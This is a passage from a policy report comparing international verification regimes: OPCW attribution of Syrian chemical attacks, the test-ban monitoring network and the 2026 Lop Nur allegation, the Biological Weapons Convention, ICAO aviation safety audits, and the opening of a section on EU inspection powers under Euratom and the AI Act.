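| Marea, 1 September 2015 | OPCW team | Islamic State |
| Um-Housh, September 2016 | Joint investigation | Islamic State |
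| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | OPCW team | Syrian air force |
| Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | OPCW team | Syrian air force |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Joint investigation | Syria |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | OPCW team | Syrian air force |
| Douma, April 2018 | OPCW team | Syrian air force |

The three findings that the Islamic State was responsible are evidence against the charge that investigators had decided in advance to blame the government. But they don't disprove it, because neither Russia nor the West wanted to protect the Islamic State.

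Physical evidence found later is more persuasive. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that in May 2026 inspectors found undeclared aerial bombs of the kind used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. They also found rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. These discoveries fit the findings against the Syrian government, though matching weapons can't show who ordered the attacks. UN News' *Syria* reports that in June Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and questioned how quickly it was assigning blame for the new finds.

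### The suspension of Syria's voting rights

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered the three attacks on Ltamenah. Abdulghany's July 2026 article, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, summarises the team's conclusion that the air force probably used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital.

Attribution also mattered because Syria had declared in 2013 that it was giving up all its chemical weapons. If the Fact-Finding Mission reported only that someone had used sarin in 2017, Syria could reply that rebels had made it. Once investigators attributed the sarin to Syria's air force, the declaration had to be false or incomplete. The Conference had drawn the same inference about Khan Shaykhun in its 2018 decision.

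In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve every open question about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. The decision passed by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*.

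This was the first time the organisation had imposed this penalty on a member, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria remained a party to the convention, with all its obligations, and its diplomats could still attend meetings. It lost its vote in a body where its side was already being outvoted. In November 2023 the Conference went a little further and urged members to stop toxic chemicals and the equipment for making them from reaching Syria.

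The team cannot convict suspects, arrest them or summon them to court. Its reports go to the Executive Council, which can bring grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Any binding penalty would have to come from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The 2018 vote therefore allowed the team to name a culprit without Russia's consent, but Russia can still block a binding penalty.

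The evidence may still be used in court. By October 2026 Syria's new government held 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial before a special court, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. If Assad had not fallen, the evidence would probably have gone unused in court until a suspect travelled to a country willing to prosecute.

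### Syria's incomplete declaration

A separate group of inspectors had been examining Syria's declaration since 2014 and had found problems with its correctness and completeness. The secretariat has raised 26 issues, and by late May 2026 it had resolved seven. The other 19 could involve large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

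Destroying what Syria had declared was therefore the easier part. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But Syria declared 26 locations in total, and the secretariat has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved.

Under Assad, inspectors could do little to settle the matter. Formal consultations in Damascus resumed in October 2023 after a gap of more than two and a half years. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*, Britain complained that year about the limits Syria placed on visits, while Russia insisted that Syria had fulfilled its obligations. The OPCW Executive Council's 2025 decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, described the whole period as "more than 11 years of obstruction".

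The inspectors' legal rights did not change when Assad fell. In February 2025 the director-general, Fernando Arias, visited President al-Sharaa, and in March inspectors began visiting suspected sites. They had visited more than 20 by May 2026. At one they found decaying barrels under the soil, and samples from the barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. They also interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of sealed boxes of documents.

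The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors reached several undeclared sites in the north of Syria's coastal region and in the centre of the country. They reported finding dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 and that the sites also held ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it.

In June Syria amended its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, all of them empty. It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

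The Syrian government's cooperation has not solved every problem. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave the country on 17 March 2026, and they did not return until it eased. Assad's officials had also hidden or destroyed records. Katoub told *Arms Control Today* ("New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria") that he did not believe Syria could ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

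The 2021 decision suspended Syria's rights until the director-general reported that it had completed all the steps demanded in 2020. In May 2026 it had formally completed none of them. But in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had already allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that the decision created no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the proposal.

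The new government was helping to uncover weapons that its predecessor had hidden, so it would have been perverse to keep punishing it for them. But the original condition now looks less firm than it did in 2021, and any state that loses its vote in future can ask for the same treatment, regardless of the text's wording on precedent.

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

The convention's challenge inspections are a stronger tool than any of these. Under Article IX, a member can demand one at any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours.

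On paper, this power is much stronger than the IAEA's special inspection, and an inspection goes ahead if the Council is deadlocked. But no member has used the power since the convention took effect in 1997.

The reasons are partly guesswork, since governments seldom explain a decision not to act. One likely reason is that the secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection, so a government has to make the accusation. That government may have to reveal intelligence to say where inspectors should look, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. If the Council decides the request was abusive, it can also make the accuser pay for the inspection.

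An inspection that finds nothing may be worse than no inspection. The accused state can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which may be long enough to move a small stock of munitions or clean a laboratory. The state could then claim that the OPCW had cleared it.

Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisoning, the United Kingdom accused Russia but invited OPCW experts to take samples in England instead of demanding to inspect a Russian laboratory. The experts confirmed the UK's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. This gave the UK independent support for part of its case without the risk of an inspection that found nothing.

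In Syria, a challenge inspection would have added little to the inspectors' legal rights. A September 2013 decision by the Executive Council, endorsed by the Security Council in Resolution 2118, already required Syria to admit inspectors to any site that another member identified as part of the weapons programme, but Syria obstructed them. Many of the alleged attacks were also in rebel-held areas, where the government could not have guaranteed access.

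There was still a case for trying because, as with Syria's reactor, a refusal would have been easier to prove than what the state was hiding. A refusal would have been most useful before 2018, when the OPCW could not yet name a culprit. After the attribution team began reporting, governments would have learned little new about Syria from a refusal.

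## The nuclear test ban and the biological weapons ban

The OPCW's members voted to let its secretariat name culprits, but under two other treaties governments have kept that judgement for themselves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of sensors, but its secretariat only supplies data and leaves states to decide what an event was. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.

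### Sensors without a verdict

The test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. In its monitoring network, seismic stations record tremors, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the network, reports that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026).

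The stations send their readings to an International Data Centre, which locates each event and screens out those that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting. The treaty text that CTBTO publishes also requires the centre to show numerically how well each event meets the screening criteria. All member states get equal access to the raw and processed data, whereas the IAEA keeps much of what it learns confidential. A government without its own seismologists can ask the centre for expert analysis, but the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the states.

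### Thirty votes for an inspection

According to FAS's analysis *Article IV*, one aim of the treaty's verification rules is to help resolve ambiguous events. Seismic data may show that the ground shook but not why, so the treaty also provides for on-site inspections.

Only a state can request an on-site inspection. Article IV, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), requires the request to be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network or technical information from the state's own satellites and sensors, so a defector's story would not be enough. The director-general tells the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The 51-state Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request's arrival, and approval requires at least 30 votes.

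An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless the organization's Council votes to stop it. Under the test ban, an inspection needs votes in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. Of the IAEA Board's 35 members, 17 supported the resolution against Syria in 2011 and 19 supported the one against Iran in June 2025. Neither share would have been enough to approve an inspection under the test ban.

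Inspections are harder to stop once inspectors are in the country. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of all its members votes to end the inspection. But they need a separate majority vote to drill, which may be the only way to reach radioactive debris underground.

The inspectors report facts, including how much access they got. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the inspection request was abusive. A state that abused the procedure can temporarily lose its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. The treaty's conference of member states, or the Council in an urgent case, "may" bring the matter to the UN's attention. Because the wording is "may" rather than the IAEA Statute's "shall", the argument over whether the IAEA's Board had to report Iran could not arise in the same form under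 this treaty.

No state can use the inspection rules yet, because the treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States and China. In the meantime, the CTBTO runs the sensors.

### The signal near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of secretly conducting nuclear test explosions, one of them on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments.

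Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, responded the same day. He said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this conclusion (CTBTO, 2026).

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network.

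Floyd then said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and both events were far below that. He said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

His two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first might have thought he was clearing China. In October 2025, he had also said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). That claim was too strong, given the 500-tonne figure.

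NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal at the same time. The signal's compression waves were strong relative to its shear waves, which can indicate an explosion, but some earthquakes look similar when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

| American claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Something happened near Lop Nur at 9:18 GMT on 22 June 2020 | The CTBTO and NORSAR both recorded a signal |
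| It was a single explosion | The waves fit an explosion or some earthquakes; the CTBTO recorded two events |
| China muffled the blast | A weak signal fits a muffled test, a very small test or an earthquake |
| China was preparing larger tests | Satellite images showed new drilling and building at Lop Nur, but not their purpose |

Muffling, or "decoupling", means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding ground. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that this could cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt but only 20 to 40 in rock. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a muffled 300-ton test there might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The network may detect explosions that small at known test sites, because analysts can compare new signals with those from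 old tests, but proving what caused a tremor is much harder than detecting it.

China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing gives the claim of a pretext some weight, though it does not show that the accusation is false. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before making his allegation.

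If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, a member could have requested an inspection within days, while short-lived radioactive gases might still have been seeping from the ground. By the time the United States made its allegation, more than five years later, those gases would have decayed. The request would still have needed 30 votes, based on one station's weak signal unless the United States had shared better data. Finding the right place might also have been difficult, because Floyd's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart and the treaty's protocol limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across.

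Neither the United States, the accuser, nor China, the accused, has ratified the treaty, so both have helped to keep inspectors away. They have begun to discuss alternatives. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports informal talks in 2026 about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and one source said the Americans would be open to discussing visits to test sites. Experts have also suggested putting seismic sensors in or near test sites and radiation detectors on the sites, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Singapore newspaper Zaobao. The United States also set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its own detection methods, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

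### A convention without inspectors

Governments that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but no international body checks whether they keep the promise. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

A state that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention can consult that state under Article V, either directly or at a formal meeting open to all the convention's members. Under Article VI, it can complain to the UN Security Council and supply evidence. The Council may then open an investigation, and members have promised to cooperate with it.

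Russia tried both in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, claiming that the United States and Ukraine were violating the convention in Ukrainian biological laboratories. The formal meeting in Geneva that September ended without consensus on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). The United States said that it and Ukraine had rebutted every point. China said some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered.

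On 24 October Russia complained to the Council and attached a draft resolution, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). The draft would have set up a commission to investigate and report by 30 November. All 15 Council members would have sat on it, so Russia and one of the countries it accused would have been among the investigators.

The Council voted on 2 November. Only Russia and China supported the draft, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed it and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even if nobody had a veto.

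*Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons Convention* (United Nations, 2022) records the abstainers' reasons. Ireland and Albania said that Russia had produced no credible evidence. Mexico doubted that any commission could finish its work in 28 days, and Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also drafted the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI, noting that the Council had never used it before. Brazil and India called for a binding verification protocol.

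The Council seems to have been right to reject this request, because a complaint should need some evidence behind it. But any permanent member could just as easily veto a well-founded request to investigate itself or an ally, and no independent body could investigate instead.

### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General has a separate power to investigate alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The General Assembly gave him this power in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can report an alleged attack. He can then send a team without asking the Council, so no permanent member can veto the inquiry.

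The UN Secretary-General has no standing inspectorate, so he chooses the team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team also needs a country's permission to enter. The Secretary-General's 2013 mission to Syria confirmed the sarin attack on Ghouta but, like the OPCW's later Fact-Finding Mission, had no mandate to say who was responsible. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism to investigate an alleged biological attack.

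The mechanism covers only the *use* of weapons. If a government suspects that a laboratory is developing a biological weapon but nobody has used it, as in most of Russia's allegations, the Secretary-General's experts have no mandate to investigate.

### Talks on verification

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, with verification among its seven topics. By the end of the group's ninth session, held in Geneva in August 2026, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of the draft report's text, according to the convention's UN support staff (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

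The talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) may be further from success than they appear. The BWC Working Group operates by consensus, and no delegation is bound by its agreement to a paragraph unless the whole report is adopted. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. Delegates had also set aside one of the hardest issues, the role of consensus in any new bodies.

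Even if delegates adopt the whole draft, there will be no biological weapons inspectors soon. The draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification arrangements might be possible. It would also create one mechanism to advise on science and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The current working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their development.

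### Neutral data and unresolved accusations

There is a good case for a secretariat that only supplies data. The CTBTO depends on government-owned stations in countries it might one day have to accuse. A government that expected a verdict against it could stop sending data or refuse to host stations. Sharing all the data also lets governments check each other's claims. When the United States cited PS23, other governments could look at the station's data themselves.

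But neutrality can also be a reason to let a secretariat judge. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated than those of a rival state. It also notes that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. A rule that requires one government to accuse another may therefore fail in the cases that matter most. However, the OPCW lost what little trust Russia had in it once it began to name culprits.

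The Lop Nur case does not show that the ban on judgement did much harm. NORSAR was free to say whether China had tested a bomb, but it could not tell either. Investigators needed better evidence, probably from the site itself, and the power to issue verdicts would not have given the CTBTO that evidence. The secretariat could, however, tell the public how strongly its data favour an explosion over an earthquake, without saying whether anyone broke the treaty. Floyd came close to doing this in his second statement, after his first had left a misleading impression.

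No international network collects data under the biological convention, so data cannot do much to replace judgement. In 2022 a neutral team that could visit the Ukrainian laboratories and report only what it saw would have been useful, mainly to Ukraine and the United States. It could have checked claims about particular buildings and samples, though it could not have proved that nobody had ever done weapons work there, since vaccine research uses much of the same equipment. Without such a team, other governments had to choose between Russia's documents and the denials of the countries it accused.

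## Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, audits nearly every government without needing an accusation first. Governments created it through the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which they follow common safety standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control. ICAO writes the standards, national authorities license the airlines and enforce the rules, and ICAO's auditors check whether those authorities do so. If the auditors find a serious gap, ICAO can tell every other government and eventually the public, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

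### Auditing the regulator

In 1996, ICAO began assessing safety oversight in states that volunteered, and it gave the full report only to the assessed state. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) recounts that these assessments found numerous weaknesses. Governments then agreed to compulsory audits from 1999. However, the model agreement that states sign with ICAO calls the audits "mandatory" but also says they take place "always with the consent of the State".

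Auditors examine eight elements of a state's oversight system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for 159 states:

| Element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
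| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and training for inspectors | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on airlines, pilots and others before they may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
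| 8. Resolving problems | Timely correction, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five elements cover what a state sets up, and the last three what it does in practice. Over the decade, the first five rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points and the last three by only 3.7. Passing a law or writing a manual is presumably easier than inspecting an airline every year and making it fix what the inspectors find.

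In the audits of 2022 to 2024, teams worked from a list of 790 standard questions. One is whether the authority has procedures for registering aircraft. The state has to produce evidence, and if it produces too little, the auditors mark the answer "not satisfactory". A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

ICAO's audits weight every question equally, which makes scores easy to compare but means that a question about paperwork for the aircraft register counts as much as one about inspections of airlines. If all 790 questions apply, each is worth about 0.13 percentage points. ICAO has since picked out 212 priority questions that bear more directly on safety, and it calculates a separate score for them.

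Auditors may also visit airlines and other companies, accompanied by officials from the national authority. Under the 2011 manual, which ICAO has since revised, they can record any danger they see there only as a finding against the state. An auditor who notices a badly maintained aircraft, for example, can ask why the regulator missed it. This mandate is still broader than the nuclear one, under which an inspector who notices a failing cooling system can issue no finding about it.

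### Monitoring between visits

Since 2013 ICAO has also monitored states between audits. Governments fill in questionnaires and assess themselves online, and bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) share information. ICAO combines this information with accident rates, traffic levels and earlier scores to decide which states to visit.

If a state's information is inconsistent, ICAO can send the state a mandatory information request. ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP*, a training module for governments, explains that if the state does not reply, every question in the request becomes "not satisfactory". ICAO therefore does not have to prove that anything is wrong, and a government gains little by not replying.

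The programme is thinly staffed for its size. ICAO (2025) reports that it carried out 42 audits from 2022 to 2024, six of them limited to priority questions. At that rate, ICAO would need more than 13 years to re-audit the 187 states it has covered so far. Six states have never had an audit: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. ICAO also depends on governments to lend it auditors, much as the UN did for its inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s.

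States cannot easily refuse an audit, but they can postpone it. They postponed ten activities in those three years, some too late for ICAO to arrange a visit elsewhere. Under ICAO's current manual, its response can escalate from an information request to a formal safety concern. A government that keeps auditors away from its regulator may therefore receive the kind of public finding it hoped to avoid.

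Every member state can read the full audit results on a restricted website, while the public sees only how well each state has implemented the eight elements. ICAO discloses less about its separate audits of aviation *security*, which cover threats such as bombs and hijacking. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that even member states see only two charts of an audited state's results. At the end of 2024, 11 states had a total of 24 unresolved security concerns, but ICAO's published report does not name those states. This secrecy makes sense because a public description of a gap in an airport's screening could help someone exploit it.

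### A significant safety concern

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". Auditors can raise one when a state lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, "resulting in an immediate safety risk to international civil aviation". A poor overall score is not enough. The procedure runs as follows:

1. An audit team tells the state about the problem as soon as it finds it, so that the state can begin to fix it. Staff in Montreal can also raise a concern from monitoring data.
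2. A committee at headquarters confirms or dismisses the concern within 15 days.
3. If the committee confirms it, ICAO notifies the state, which has 15 days to respond with evidence.
4. If the response resolves the problem, the matter ends there. Otherwise, ICAO posts the concern on the restricted website and announces it to member states in a bulletin.
5. If the concern is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO publishes it on its public website.
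6. Once the committee accepts that the state has fixed the problem, ICAO removes the notice immediately. If the evidence is insufficient, the notice stays up and the state has to keep working.

The committee consists of ICAO officials and technical specialists. Governments do not vote on whether to publish, so a state cannot block publication by finding allies on a council. ICAO also sets deadlines, after which it publishes the problem unless the state has fixed it, whereas the IAEA's Board of Governors took fifteen months to report its 2025 finding on Iran.

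The audits' narrow subject makes this easier. ICAO officials decide whether a regulator checked an airline properly before licensing it, which is much less contentious than deciding whether a government is building a bomb. Member states also agreed to the deadlines before anyone knew which states would be embarrassed by them.

Publishing a significant safety concern does not always lead to a quick fix. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO identified eleven such concerns and resolved five. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were still open in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One had been open since 2018.

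It is also unclear what passengers should conclude from such a notice. ICAO defines a concern in terms of an immediate risk, but explains in its FAQ that a concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" and shows only that the state's oversight is inadequate. It refers people asking about a particular airline to travel advice from national or regional authorities.

### Thailand, from audit to resolution

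ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how the Thai Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that the country met only 21 of 100 criteria, with problems in areas including personnel licensing and training.

By March 2015, ICAO had judged Thailand's proposed remedies inadequate and informed other governments. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand had not resolved the safety concern by 18 June, and ICAO published it.

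The Thai government replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority that October, then made the country's international airlines go through certification again. Several had not finished by September 2017, and the authority suspended their international flights. ICAO inspectors returned that month to check the work, and ICAO lifted the concern on 6 October 2017, more than two years after publishing it.

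ICAO put pressure on the Thai government rather than dealing with those airlines directly, and the government then stopped them from flying abroad. This is slower than grounding an unsafe airline, but it left Thailand with a better regulator, which would have been unlikely if ICAO had just banned a few companies.

### Market access

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences, provided the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Governments therefore have a reason to care about ICAO's findings on other countries. If a country's regulator does not apply the standards, other governments have grounds to refuse entry to its airlines.

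The United States makes its own assessments through the FAA, which places a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States and can continue existing ones only under closer supervision. Because the FAA, like ICAO, assesses the regulator, the restriction also applies to well-run airlines.

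Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. The list can include a single airline or every airline that a particular state oversees, so the EU can act on evidence about an individual airline. ICAO's audits are not designed to produce such evidence.

ICAO, the FAA and the EU did not agree about Thailand. The FAA moved the country to Category 2 on 1 December 2015, though no Thai airline was flying to the United States by then. The EU decided later that month not to ban any Thai airlines. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, but the FAA kept Thailand in Category 2 until April 2025. An ICAO finding can prompt other governments to act, but they decide for themselves when to impose and lift restrictions.

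Most governments want their airlines to be able to land abroad, so they have a continuing reason to satisfy foreign regulators. North Korea and Syria had no similar reason to let inspectors into the North Korean waste sites and the Syrian reactor, which were valuable to them only if inspectors stayed out. A country's aviation authority may even welcome a bad audit, because it can use the findings to show the finance ministry why it needs more inspectors.

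The threat of losing market access is weaker against a state that has already lost it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European and American governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back their aircraft. Russia instead let its airlines register the aircraft in Russia, although many were still registered abroad. ICAO raised a significant safety concern that year, but Russia had few Western routes left to lose, and the concern was still open at the end of 2024.

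The threat also affects some countries more than others. The United States and the EU control markets that most airlines want to enter, while a small country that doubts an American regulator would mostly hurt its own travellers by refusing American flights. ICAO's audits reduce this imbalance a little, because they apply the same questions to every country. The United States and China both had full audits in 2024.

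### Reporting infractions under Article 54

ICAO's political body is its Council of 36 member states. Article 54 of the Chicago Convention requires the Council to report to all member states any infraction of the convention and any failure to carry out the Council's recommendations. If a state does not take appropriate action within a reasonable time after notice of an infraction, the Council must also report the infraction to the Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

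Falling below an ICAO standard is not automatically an infraction of the convention, because Article 38 allows a state to depart from a standard if it notifies the organization of the difference. However, only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences.

The Council has seldom used these powers, but it took two cases to the Assembly in 2022. One concerned Belarus, whose authorities had used a false bomb threat in May 2021 to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk and then arrested a journalist on board. The other concerned Russia's violations of Ukrainian airspace and its double registration of aircraft. The Assembly condemned both countries' conduct, and Russia failed to win re-election to the Council at the same session.

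Neither report grounded a plane, and the Assembly's condemnation did not make Russia give up the leased aircraft. An Article 54 report mainly adds a collective judgement to facts that governments may already have. A significant safety concern is more useful for ordinary weaknesses in oversight, because officials can issue one in weeks without asking the Council to accuse a fellow member.

### Whether the audits made flying safer

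ICAO has tried to estimate the effect of its audits on accidents. It applied the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 to the traffic in each year up to 2024, and compared this projection with the actual number of fatal accidents. Fatal accidents fell after 1999 although traffic grew, so the actual number was well below the projection.

This comparison cannot show how much the audits contributed, because aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training also improved after 1999. ICAO acknowledges that other efforts played a part, but its analysis has no comparison group. A better study would compare accident rates in states audited early with those in similar states audited later.

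Audit scores measure more directly what the programme is trying to change. Among states with more than one audit under continuous monitoring, 50 results improved by an average of 20.76 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.34. The average overall gain was 4.94 points, which ICAO takes as a sign that audits have a positive effect.

The more recent results are less encouraging. From 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, a net loss of about 0.2 points per audit. ICAO may have chosen to visit states where it expected problems, so the decline does not show that oversight is getting worse worldwide. The earlier gains are also uncertain evidence, because a state that knows the questions in advance can raise its score without improving its inspections by as much.

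The evidence that publication works is even weaker. Thailand rebuilt its regulator after ICAO published the concern, but it was also facing restrictions from Japan, South Korea and the United States. The case shows that publicity and lost business can work together, but not how much publicity would achieve alone.

### What an audit can miss

ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* says that the programme aims to assess a state's ability to oversee safety, rather than how far the state has implemented each standard. A regulator with good laws and enough inspectors can therefore score highly and still miss falsified maintenance records at a dangerous airline. An airline may also be very careful even though its regulator is weak.

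A capable regulator can also make a bad decision. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding its new flight-control software, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's auditors can check whether a regulator has a proper procedure for approving aircraft, but they do not repeat the engineering analysis for each model.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, governments grounded the aircraft without waiting for an ICAO finding. China did so on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March, and the United States, whose regulator had approved the aircraft, on 13 March.

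## Inspectors with authority over companies in the European Union

ICAO can publish a government's failings, but it has no authority over the airlines that the government licenses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sanction companies directly under two inspection regimes. It runs nuclear safeguards under the Euratom Treaty of 1957. It also enforces the AI Act of 2024, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do so against companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

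### Euratom's inspectors

Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear materials from "their intended uses as declared by the users" (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). On this wording, a Euratom inspector could object to any undeclared change of use, even a peaceful one.

Companies answer directly to the Commission. Anyone who runs a plant that uses or reprocesses nuclear material must declare the plant's basic technical features and keep records of the material. Article 81 gives inspectors much the same access as the IAEA Statute does, in almost the same words.

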